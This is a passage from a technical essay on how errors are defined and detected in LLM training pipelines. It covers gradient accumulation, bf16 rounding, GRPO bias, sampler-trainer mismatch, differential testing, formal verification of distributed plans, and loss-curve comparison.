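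Anyone who trusts outside numerical code is making a substantial assumption. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five top entries in a contest for fast matrix routines on GPUs. All five had passed every accuracy test in the contest, but each failed on some new inputs from the contest's own generator. The winner failed 155 of 1,050 test cases.

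Later formal work narrows the gap. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves that backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives the exact derivative for any network in its format, provided that the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct. This theorem again concerns real numbers, but the paper also defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic bit by bit in Lean and proves that its basic operations return the properly rounded result, except where numbers overflow or become undefined. The proof does not cover GPU code, whose correctness is an explicit assumption. The exact arithmetic is also slow. One step in training a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean. Other researchers have proved that a distributed training program computes the same thing as its single-device version.

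Rounding is still the least developed part. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and found 13 that concern numerical methods. They have begun a library to fill this gap, and proofs are becoming less work to produce. They point to the company Axiom, whose AI agents and staff took 24 days to put the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, into Lean. But in training it is often unclear what statement should be proved.

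### One large batch or several small ones

When a batch does not fit in memory, developers split it into smaller batches. The pipeline computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients together before updating the weights. Developers use this method, called gradient accumulation, to get the update the full batch would have given.

Suppose the first small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0 and the second has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

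Average over tokens: (10 × 4.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.2

Average over batches: (4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0

The choice affects the gradient as well as the reported loss. In the first calculation, every token has a weight of 1/100. In the second, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short batch and 1/180 in the long batch, so the short batch's tokens count nine times as much.

Until late 2024, common training libraries computed the second average. According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a report by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, a developer called Zhaofeng first noticed the discrepancy in 2021 and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. The discrepancy remained when researchers added the gradients in 32-bit precision, which was evidence against the popular explanation of rounding error. Unsloth's engineers then trained with 16 examples per update, split in different ways,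 and got different loss curves. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the curves coincided, which showed that the division was the cause.

Unsloth also offered a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that the small batches have equal total losses. Without that assumption, the method can give a lower loss. If the 10 tokens have a mean loss of 2.0 and the 90 tokens have a mean loss of 4.0, the average over tokens is 3.8, while the average over batches is still 3.0. Short texts probably tend to have higher mean losses, because their tokens have less context before them, and that would explain why the faulty method gave a higher loss in all of Unsloth's runs.

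People disagreed about whether 3.0 is a bug or the output of another algorithm. In a Hacker News thread titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behavior a feature because it gave every example equal weight, while the fix gave every token equal weight. Another replied that this was hardly a free choice, because only the token average corresponds to maximizing the probability of the data. One of Unsloth's founders replied that training on the full batch weights all tokens equally, and that the fix made accumulation equivalent to it. *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), from Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, partly supported both views. It defined "the correct loss" as the total loss over all tokens divided by the number of tokens, but also described the old behavior as mostly a default that users should have changed.

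The average over batches is hard to defend as an algorithm in its own right, because it depends on how the examples are split into small batches. A developer whose GPU could hold all 100 tokens at once would get 2.2 from the same data and settings. Equal weight per example would be a coherent rule, but the old code followed it only when each small batch held one example. The cloud provider Fireworks AI lets its customers divide by the number of tokens or the number of sequences, and presents both as ways to make the update independent of how the batch was split.

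The value 3.0 was a bug because it conflicted with the stated purpose of gradient accumulation. If developers had wanted each small batch to count equally, 3.0 would have been correct and 2.2 would have been the error.

The stated purpose also left some details open. Hugging Face's 2024 text divides by all tokens that are not padding. The current documentation, Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, divides by the number of prediction targets, which is smaller because nothing predicts the first token of a text, so a five-token text has four targets. The same problem returns when several GPUs share a batch, because each GPU has only its own token count. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), muellerzr, an engineer on the Transformers team, shows how the GPUs can exchange their counts, but leaves users to decide whether exactness is worth the extra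 time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, openly accepts small variations of this sort, and a departure that developers knowingly accept no longer looks like an error.

### Updates that vanish in rounding

Wen and colleagues report a case in which the program followed the correct formula, but most of the updates had no effect. The pipeline used AdamW with a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, although the loss looked normal.

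The cause is the spacing of bf16 numbers. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighboring numbers are about 0.00012 apart. AdamW scales its changes so that a typical one is no larger than the learning rate, here 0.000005. If the weight is about 0.02, the new value is much closer to the old number than to the next one, so the processor rounds it back. The next step starts from the same weight, and its change is rounded away too. A hundred equal changes should move the weight by 0.0005, or about four spacings, but rounding leaves it where it started.

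At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude can change. If a network's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common scale, about 92% of them are too large to change. This rough estimate agrees with the measured share, although real layers differ in scale.

Every addition in this run was correct by the rules of bf16 arithmetic. Certigrad's theorem would not have ruled out the problem, because the theorem is about real numbers and gradients. Selsam and colleagues treated rounding as conceptually distinct from the algorithmic mistakes they wanted to eliminate, but in this run rounding kept most of the algorithm from taking effect.

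The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit format and apply the updates to it. For a model with 70 billion weights, the copy takes up 280 gigabytes, so some developers omit it. Whether the lost updates are errors depends on what those developers intended. Nearly every update was wrong if they meant "AdamW", but none was if they meant "AdamW with weights stored and rounded in bf16". Wen and colleagues define an update as correct if it matches, within rounding bounds, the one that the recipe's optimizer settings define, and they recompute it in 64-bit arithmetic to check.

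### A published formula that others call biased

Developers may also follow a published formula exactly and then hear that the formula is wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is an example. For each question, the reward code scores a group of answers, and each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

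Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by answer length and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards both introduce a bias. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.5, dividing by length gives each token −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so the model learns to make its wrong answers long. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of eight answers are correct and about 0.33 if only one is, so the division increases the harder question's weight relative to the other's by a factor of about 1.5.

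Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In a comparison using a model with 1.5 billion weights, the model trained with GRPO kept giving longer answers even as its reward leveled off. The model trained with Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The length bias may also partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model grew longer during training, which many researchers had read as a sign of emerging reasoning skill.

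Liu and colleagues judge GRPO against the goal of maximizing expected reward rather than against its own formula. They derive the gradient of expected reward and show that GRPO's extra divisions are not part of it. Their standard is an unbiased gradient, which is also the subject of Certigrad's theorem. Even Dr. GRPO meets this standard only up to a constant. Each group's mean reward includes the answer being scored, so for groups of G answers the expected gradient is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

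Other researchers have not settled on one formula. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) discusses GRPO alongside DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This again raises the choice between weighting examples equally and weighting tokens equally. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists several more methods without length normalization. In experiments reported in *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), performance trends stayed the same under the unbiased variant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a third method as alternative fixes.

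Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source programs for PPO, an older method, and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's formula has no such division. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where texts fill a fixed length and the division is by a constant. This finding is more awkward for the intended-algorithm view than their first, because the same operation is an error in a PPO program but correct in a GRPO program, and an inspector who saw only the code and the numbers could not tell which it was.

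### Two programs for one model

People in the GRPO dispute agree on what the program computes. Another problem arises when two programs compute different results, though neither is faulty. In reinforcement learning, the sampler generates the answers and the trainer computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and use different GPU code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

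Many methods are on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers sampled from its current version. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the difference between the sampling and training programs makes these methods off-policy, because the answers come from the sampler's version of the model while the gradient formula is meant for answers from the trainer's version.

Importance sampling, the standard statistical correction, multiplies each contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the sampler 0.4, the factor is 1.25. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token, not the text before it. Correcting for the whole text requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and a ratio of 1.01 per token grows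 to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls the plain correction infeasible for this reason. Yao and colleagues cap the ratio, and their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that this stabilizes training even when the sampler is deliberately run at much lower precision.

The clearest measurements come from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). Its authors built VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM, a standard sampler. The average difference between the programs was small, but for a few tokens the probabilities differed by a factor of almost e, or 2.7. The first experiment used a 30-billion-weight model and REINFORCE, a simple method that uses each batch of answers for one update:

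| Sampler | Training reward at the end | Reward on competition mathematics at the end |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.255, after a peak of 0.574 | 0.067, after a peak of 0.293 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

In a second experiment, with GRPO and a smaller model, the reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. GRPO also needs the probability that each token had when the model produced it, which pipelines either recompute in the trainer or take from the sampler. The reward eventually collapsed to almost zero with the recomputed value, and fell to about 0.4 with the sampler's. The team thinks the second failure happened because the updates improved the trainer's version of the model but not the sampler's. In the first ten steps of a related test, 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction without VeXact, and none did with it. Capping ratios and rejecting some answers together came close to matching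 the VeXact run. All of these experiments used mathematics problems, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

The error lies in the relation between the two programs, since each computes a legitimate approximation of the same network. Researchers disagree about the remedy. VeXact restores the on-policy method, and capped ratios approximate it. *Beyond Precision* treats the mismatch as an optimization problem and adjusts the learning rate over time. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) leaves the difference in place and introduces a new objective for off-policy data. In a pipeline built for that objective, the same difference in probabilities is not an error.

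### What fixes the intention

The philosopher Saul Kripke described this difficulty in 1982. He imagined a function called "quus" that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise returns 5. If a calculator returns 5 for 68 + 57, it can be described as adding and malfunctioning, or as computing quus correctly. Nothing in the machine determines which description is right. Kripke concluded that a malfunction exists only relative to the program the designer intended, and added that a designer might even intend to make use of melting wires. Likewise, the average of 3.0 is wrong if the designer intended a token average, but correct if the designer intended a batch average.

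Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, holds that a description becomes a specification when people give it authority over a product. If the two disagree, the product is at fault, whereas a disagreement between a scientific theory and the facts counts against the theory. In machine learning, a description can switch between these roles. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* rederives GRPO-style methods without assuming that the data come from the current model, and finds that they have an off-policy interpretation. The mathematics may well be good, but when researchers revise a description to fit what programs already do, they are using it as a theory and can no longer use it to show that those programs are wrong.

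Intentions also exist at several levels of detail. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, in their work on miscomputation, follow a system from its specification through the design of an algorithm and its implementation down to its execution, and show that different errors belong to different levels. A physical malfunction is only one type. Each of the four cases above is correct at one level and departs from another:

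| What the pipeline does | Agrees with | Departs from |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the loss over small batches | The code as written | The full-batch loss |
| Rounds small updates away | The rules of bf16 arithmetic | The AdamW formula |
| Divides by answer length under GRPO | The published objective | The gradient of expected reward |
| Samples and trains with different programs | Each program's own arithmetic | The on-policy method |

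Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe argue that what a deep learning model does depends more on the curation of its data than on its algorithms, and that such a model implements no specification. In their view, developers can therefore validate it only by experiment and cannot call it correct. This is persuasive for the trained network, and it fits the absence of specified weights. Other parts of the pipeline can still be correct. Certigrad shows that people can prove mathematically that a program computes a gradient correctly, although the proof gives them no information about how the trained model will behave.

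### Writing the algorithm down first

To address the worry about shifting intentions, developers should write down and date the algorithm before the run starts. If they later prefer another method, they issue a new version but still judge the old run by the old one. Dividing by length is then not an error in a run whose written algorithm is GRPO, and the complaint of Liu and colleagues is a criticism of the design. The same division is an error if the written algorithm is PPO, even if the resulting model is good.

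Writing down the intended algorithm would settle most of the practical cases. The document has to state what the loss is divided by, which format the pipeline stores the weights in, and how closely the sampler and trainer must agree. Fireworks AI's named settings already specify what the loss is divided by. Wen and colleagues keep the definition of a correct step and the rules for passing and failing unchanged within each version of their system, so that two results are judged by the same standard. They also insert a known fault into a copy of the data and require the check to catch it, to make sure that a tolerance does not hide real faults.

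The document will still have gaps. Few developers would have thought to require matching probabilities before anyone had seen training collapse without them, and a run from that time neither meets nor breaks a requirement that nobody had written. Adding detail closes such gaps but makes the document longer and harder to check, and a description with no gaps would itself be a program.

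## Errors as departures from a reference implementation

If a complete description of the intended algorithm would itself be a program, developers can use a program as the description. They pick one they trust, the reference implementation, and run it on the same input as the program under test. Software engineers call this differential testing. A difference between the two results counts as an error if it exceeds some tolerance.

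Developers can compare a training program with its reference implementation after one training step or even one layer. The reference implementation also specifies details that a design document may leave open, such as what to divide the loss by.

Someone has to choose the reference implementation and the tolerance, which is how far a program's results may differ from the reference. Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because they add numbers in different orders. The tolerance therefore has to be large enough to allow harmless rounding differences but small enough to catch bugs. If the reference itself is wrong, correct programs can fail the test.

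### Measuring how far rounding errors spread

Engineers who divide a model among many GPUs often have a simpler version of the training program that runs on one. They commonly test the distributed program by training with both and checking whether the loss curves differ by a few percent. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that made the distributed program look up the wrong entries in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The loss curves took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. The paper's system, also called TTrace, found the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the two programs' intermediate results from a single step.

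These intermediate results are tensors, which are arrays of numbers. To compare a tensor A from the reference with its counterpart B from the distributed program, TTrace computes

relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A is (3, 4) and B is (3, 4.1), the relative error is 0.1 / 5 = 0.02.

One fixed limit for this number would not work. Every operation rounds its result, and later layers inherit the rounding errors of earlier ones, so a difference that is normal in layer 100 may indicate a bug in layer 2. TTrace therefore measures what is normal for each tensor. The unit of measurement is machine epsilon, the relative error from rounding a single number, which is about 0.4% in bf16. The procedure has five steps:

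1. TTrace runs the reference twice. Before the second run, it changes the inputs at random by about one machine epsilon. The differences between the runs show how far a disturbance of this size spreads, and they give a separate threshold for each tensor.
2. The user adds notes on how the distributed program splits each tensor among the GPUs.
3. TTrace gives both programs the same initial weights and data, runs one training step in each, and records the inputs, outputs and gradients of the network's modules.
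4. It reassembles the split tensors and compares them with the reference, reporting every relative error above the threshold. It also reports missing or overlapping pieces, and copies that should be identical but are not.
5. To locate a bug, it runs both programs again but overwrites the input of every module with the same generated numbers. An error in one module can then no longer spread to the next, so the faulty module stands out.

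The thresholds are reliable only if layers do not greatly amplify small changes. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a newly initialized transformer layer enlarges a small change by a factor of at most slightly more than 1. The expected rounding error of the outputs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and their measurements on models with up to 128 layers fit this result. The proof does not cover weights that have already changed in training, and the corresponding result for gradients also assumes that the backward pass is numerically stable.

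Jiang and colleagues tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used framework for distributed training, and a companion library. TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs they had reproduced and three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Two of the known bugs caused errors of about 100 machine epsilons, while ordinary rounding in a correct distributed program caused errors of about one, so the exact threshold for flagging a bug hardly matters.

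### Plumbline's limit of four times the noise

The gap was much narrower in Amazon's Plumbline system, whose engineers mainly check whether a training framework handles a newly released model correctly. In what they call the step check, they take the model's first layers and run one training step in the framework and one in a reference, usually the model's code from Hugging Face. The reference runs on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic and reads one document at a time, so it shares no GPU code with the framework and does not split the work among GPUs or pack several documents into one sequence. The engineers then repeat the check with other supported settings, because a layer that is correct under one setting can be wrong under another.

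For each group of weights, such as those of the attention mechanism, Plumbline compares the framework's gradient g with the reference gradient g<sub>ref</sub>:

s = ‖g − g<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖g<sub>ref</sub>‖

The group fails if s > 4 × max(F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub>)

F<sub>1</sub> is the run-to-run noise, the value of s between two runs of the unchanged recipe. F<sub>2</sub> is the precision noise, the value of s between the reference in bf16 and the reference in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, if F<sub>1</sub> is 0.005 and F<sub>2</sub> is 0.02, the group fails when s exceeds 0.08.

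Wen and colleagues checked this limit on three models and three frameworks. The unchanged recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger noise floor where they knew of no defect. Steps that had a known defect and failed had errors at least 4.35 times that floor.

A limit of 4 separates these two groups, but so would 3.5 or 4.3. A correct layer only 17% noisier than the noisiest one so far would fail the check, and a defect 9% weaker than the weakest one in the failing group, which had an error of 4.35, would pass. Because that group includes only defects with errors above 4, it does not show how many defects cause smaller errors and pass. A false alarm takes some engineering time, because a person reviews every reported problem, but nobody investigates a step that has passed.

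Some errors are far larger than any plausible noise. When Wen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its layers split across eight GPUs, the gradient for the query-normalization weights, which rescale numbers inside the attention mechanism, came out eight times too large. The GPUs had already added up their shares of this gradient, so each held the full sum, but the program then added the eight full sums together. For these weights alone, s is (8 − 1) / 1 = 7.

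Whether the check detects the same error depends on how engineers group the weights. If the affected weights contributed 1% of a larger group's gradient norm, s for the whole group would be 0.07, below the limit of 0.08 in the example above, and the check would miss the error.

The size of s doesn't measure harm either. A constant factor of 8 in a gradient largely cancels out in AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The inflated gradient could still affect other weights if the pipeline limits the total size of the gradient, as many do. The factor of 8 is an error relative to the reference whether or not it makes the trained model worse.

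### Parts of a run with an exact answer

Much of Plumbline does not need a noise limit, because many parts of a pipeline have one correct output:

| Part of the run | Reference | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Turning conversations into tokens | The official chat template and tokenizer | Exact match for every example |
| Exchanging numbers among GPUs | The result that follows from the operation's definition | Exact match on every GPU |
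| Loading the model | The released checkpoint | Exact match |
| Exporting the trained model | The released checkpoint, after one step with a learning rate of 0 | Match bit for bit |
| Updating the weights | A recomputation in 64-bit arithmetic | Match within rounding bounds |
| Computing the gradient | The model's own code, usually from Hugging Face | At most four times the noise |

The export check trains with a learning rate of 0, so the correct weights are known in advance. Every weight must keep its original value, and any change in the exported file comes from a fault. In a similar check on loading, Plumbline fills every weight with the special value "not a number" before it loads the model, so that a weight the loading code skips is easy to spot.

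In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied the system to 13 combinations of three frameworks and five models. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They first found 29 of the silent problems with checks that compare one part of the pipeline with a reference, one with a complete trial run, and two by reading the code.

The checks on data, loading, saving, exporting and weight updates, where the rule is usually an exact match, found 23 of those 29 silent problems. The step check, whose noise limit is debatable, was the first to find the other six. Most of the evidence for this method therefore does not depend on the exact noise limit. However, the exact checks do not cover the forward and backward passes, which make up most of the computation in training.

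### Proving that two plans agree

A tolerance is unnecessary if someone can prove that two programs compute the same thing. Jiang and colleagues rejected this approach because distributed programs contain hand-written GPU code that is very hard to translate into formulas. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by proving statements about the execution plan instead of the code. The plan is a graph of all the operations in one training step, showing what each GPU computes and what the GPUs exchange.

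Suppose a layer computes y = x<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub>. In the distributed plan, one GPU computes x<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub>, another computes x<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub>, and they add the results. A test might use the inputs 2 and 3 with weights 5 and 1 and check that the answer is 13. TrainVerify leaves all four numbers as symbols and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false, to show that the distributed sum equals y for every input. If the plan leaves out the final addition, the solver returns values for which the two results differ. A test could miss this bug if x<sub>2</sub> were 0.

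Lu and colleagues call a plan equivalent to the single-device model if, for every input, each tensor of the single-device model equals the combination of its distributed pieces. Depending on how the plan splits the tensor, the pieces may be copies, parts to join end to end, or partial sums to add. Checking billions of numbers directly would be impossible, so their system divides the network into stages and shrinks the tensors in each. They prove that equivalence for the shrunken tensors implies equivalence at full size. In the largest cases, the system took 8 hours to verify a plan for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs and 9 hours to verify one for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs.

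The team also recreated 14 real bugs from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. They found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework on which they built TrainVerify. In one, a plan split a text across GPUs but didn't split the table of position codes to match, so every piece was processed as though it came at the beginning of the text.

In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a slightly different property, which they call refinement. A distributed model refines a single-device model if users can recover all the single-device outputs by rearranging, joining or adding the distributed ones. If recovering them took any further computation, that would suggest the distributed program had left something out. Their tool, Entangle, proves refinement by finding a way to recover the outputs. It can raise false alarms, for instance when engineers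 have optimized only one of the two models, though they found none in their tests.

The work grew out of bugs at ByteDance. In one, a model used an auxiliary loss to spread work evenly among its experts, the sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens. The GPUs added up their copies of this loss, so each should first have divided its copy by the number of GPUs. The program omitted the division, so with eight GPUs the auxiliary loss would have been eight times too large. In another, engineers split both the input X and the expert weights A in two. The GPUs computed X<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub> but never X<sub>1</sub>A<sub>2</sub> or X<sub>2</sub>A<sub>1</sub>. The results had the expected dimensions, so a check of array sizes would not have caught the error.

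Both systems, like Certigrad's proof, assume real numbers with unlimited digits, so TrainVerify would approve a plan that loses most of its updates to bf16 rounding. Lu and colleagues also exclude the GPU code for individual operations, the communication libraries and the handling of memory buffers. Jiang and colleagues argue for testing mainly because of these gaps, since a test compares the numbers that the hardware actually produced, whichever part contains the bug. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which extends proofs to versions of one model in different frameworks, argues instead that tests provide only empirical evidence of equivalence. A developer can use both, with a proof to cover every input to an idealized program and tests to check the real program on a few inputs.

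Even when equivalence is checked by proof, someone must decide which differences to allow. DeepSeek-V3's developers limited which machines a token could be sent to during training, to reduce communication. The single-device model has no such limit, so a strict proof of equivalence fails. Users can set TrainVerify to ignore an approximation like this one, but only they know that it is intentional.

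### Compiled and uncompiled programs

PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build neural networks, normally runs a model's operations one at a time. Its compiler, torch.compile, turns the model into faster code, partly by merging operations. The uncompiled program serves as the reference, as in tests of an ordinary compiler's optimizations.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models return wrong results without a warning. One such bug had kept the language model OLMo from training properly. The researchers also ran five existing testing tools on the PyTorch versions affected by 77 reproducible bugs, and together the tools found 26 of the bugs. The team's own tool, which uses language models to vary existing tests, found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

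The tools missed some bugs because they ran each compiled model only once. One small model returned the next number from a list each time it ran. Over six runs, the uncompiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled one returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler had reused a saved version of the model that no longer applied. The outputs first differed on the fifth run, so comparing four or fewer runs would have missed the bug.

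In other cases, it is less clear what makes a result wrong. For certain inputs, the compiled program drew its random numbers from a different generator than the uncompiled one. The developers confirmed this as a bug, although the new numbers were presumably just as random as the old ones. They were wrong only because users expect compilation to leave results unchanged. In several other bugs, the compiler used settings that allowed different rounding. A compiler may even produce a more accurate result than its reference, for example by merging two operations so that it rounds once instead of twice.

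PyTorch's developers do not treat every difference from the reference implementation as an error. Li and colleagues started with 253 reports that the compiler produced wrong results and excluded 93 because the developers had not confirmed them. The developers had replied to some of these that the behavior was expected.

### When both programs are wrong

Differential testing cannot detect a bug that affects both programs in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite TransFuzz, a tool that uses language models to search deep learning libraries for silent bugs. Of 31 such bugs it found, a comparison between CPUs and GPUs missed 30, probably because both versions of an operation rely on much of the same library code.

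When a framework first supports a model, all its settings use the same new code, so comparing one setting with another cannot reveal a mistake in that code. Comparing two frameworks is safer but not always enough. Of Plumbline's 61 problems, 27 were in outside software that the frameworks depend on, such as Megatron-LM. In one case, two frameworks left out the same table of numbers when they exported Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so checking only that both exports contained the same parts would have found no problem.

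TrainVerify has a related weakness. Lu and colleagues use nnScaler to generate both the single-device model, which is a plan for one GPU, and the distributed plan. A mistake in how nnScaler reads the original model could end up in both plans, and the proof would still succeed.

A reference can also contain a bug that the program under test does not have. For example, a program that averaged the loss correctly would have failed a comparison with the Hugging Face code before its gradient accumulation was fixed. Plumbline's engineers guard against this by choosing a version that includes all known fixes.

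Requiring strict agreement with a reference implementation can spread the reference's mistakes. In ForgeTrain, which Wen and colleagues mention, a coding agent writes a new training program. The program must match a trusted framework bit for bit on selected tensors before the agent may make it faster. This requirement catches nearly all of the agent's mistakes, but it also forces the new program to reproduce any bug in the trusted framework that affects those tensors.

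### Choosing which program to trust

When a single-device program and a distributed one disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Researchers give three reasons for calling one of them correct.

One reason to trust a reference implementation is its simplicity. Jiang and colleagues trust the single-device program because programmers are less likely to make mistakes in it. Wang and colleagues add that its designer doesn't have to think about communication between GPUs, and Lu and colleagues note that people can examine it closely as a piece of mathematics. Simplicity makes bugs less likely, but a short program can still be wrong, like the gradient code that Selsam and colleagues corrected. Simplicity helps mainly because people can compare a simple program with the algorithm they intended, so the intended algorithm is the real standard.

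Another reason to trust the reference is its independence. Wen and colleagues require that it be produced without the code under test. If two independent programs agree, they are unlikely to share a mistake, though perhaps not as unlikely as it seems. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. And when two independent programs disagree, their independence is no reason to trust one over the other.

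The last reason is that the tokenizer, chat template and code a company releases with a model have the authority to define it, much as the C standard defines the language. Wen and colleagues found that one framework's data pipeline for GLM-5.3-Flash left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so the model was not trained to stop. The pipeline was wrong because the official format includes that token in the text the model has to generate, not because mathematics requires a model to learn it.

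Treating the official release as the authority gives the clearest answer, and it can even make a bug the correct behavior. If a company trained a model with a mistake in one of its layers, the weights have adapted to that mistake, so a framework that silently corrected the formula would be running a different model from the one the company released. Yet engineers do not always follow the release. Wen and colleagues use a version with known fixes, so they accept that official code can be wrong and must be judging it by some other standard.

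In practice, engineers use a failed comparison as a reason to investigate. Wen and colleagues traced 50 of their 61 problems to specific code and confirmed a fix or workaround for every one. Once they found that a program added the same gradient twice, the choice of reference no longer mattered much, because nobody would have intended the second addition.

### Models without a reference

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation in the versions that Wen and colleagues tested, so the step check produced no pass or fail result for its layers. They considered two substitutes for the missing reference. DeepSeek's code for running the finished model covers the forward pass but not the gradients. A comparison between the framework's standard recipe and its other settings does cover the gradients, but all the settings share the code under test. Plumbline records the result of this comparison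 for information but does not count it as a pass.

A team that adapts someone else's model lacks a reference implementation only until somebody publishes one. A company that trains a new frontier model can't rely on an official release, because that release will come out of the pipeline it wants to check. Its engineers can write a second, slower program for the new layers and compare gradients on a small version of the model. That program can be simple and fairly independent, but it is no more authoritative than the first. If the two disagree, the engineers have to work out which one does what they intended.

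## Errors as departures from an expected loss curve

Developers of a new frontier model have no official release to match, but they usually know roughly how fast its loss should fall and what value it should end near. On this view, a run contains an error if its loss curve departs from the expected curve by more than some tolerance.

Comparing a run's loss with an expected curve takes little extra work, because the pipeline already records the loss. It also covers more of the pipeline than comparing single steps does, since a fault almost anywhere can affect the loss, and it allows for many acceptable sets of weights.

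Developers base the expected loss curve on an earlier run they accepted, a run at higher numerical precision, a formula fitted to small runs, or a curve shape that models of different sizes share.

### Earlier runs and more precise ones

When engineers change the software but keep the training recipe, the new loss curve should match the old one apart from noise. Wen and colleagues note that Megatron-Bridge, one of NVIDIA's training libraries, requires the loss of a resumed run to stay within 1% of that of an uninterrupted one. That check would have caught the GLM-5.3-Flash run that lost its step count. But this limit is fifty times the noise between correct runs of that model, and a fault with a quarter of the effect would have passed.

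Amazon's Plumbline also compares a trial run with an accepted earlier run, but it only records the result and does not yet use it to pass or fail anything. This caution is reasonable, since the earlier run may contain the same fault as the trial run if engineers accepted it only because its loss looked normal.

A more precise run can show whether coarser arithmetic makes the loss worse. To save time, many developers do much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format that rounds far more coarsely than 16-bit bf16. They expect the intermediate results to differ, so they compare the losses. For its V3 model of 2024, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion weights, each once mostly in FP8 and once in bf16. Over roughly a trillion tokens, the relative difference in loss stayed below 0.25% (0.005 for a loss of 2.0), which the company judged to be within the normal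 randomness of training.

Developers have since accepted larger gaps. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. NVIDIA still counted this as a success, because the two models scored almost the same on a difficult knowledge test (62.58% and 62.62%). DeepSeek had needed to justify FP8 against bf16, but a year later FP8 was the baseline for the next format. If developers compare each new format only with the previous one, small accepted increases in loss can add up.

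This tolerance is the amount of extra loss developers will accept for speed. The same 1.5% gap would be an error if it came from an unknown bug, and the two curves alone would not show which was the cause.

### A formula fitted to small runs

For a model larger than any before it, developers have no earlier run to compare with, so they extrapolate from smaller models. A common formula, called a scaling law, is

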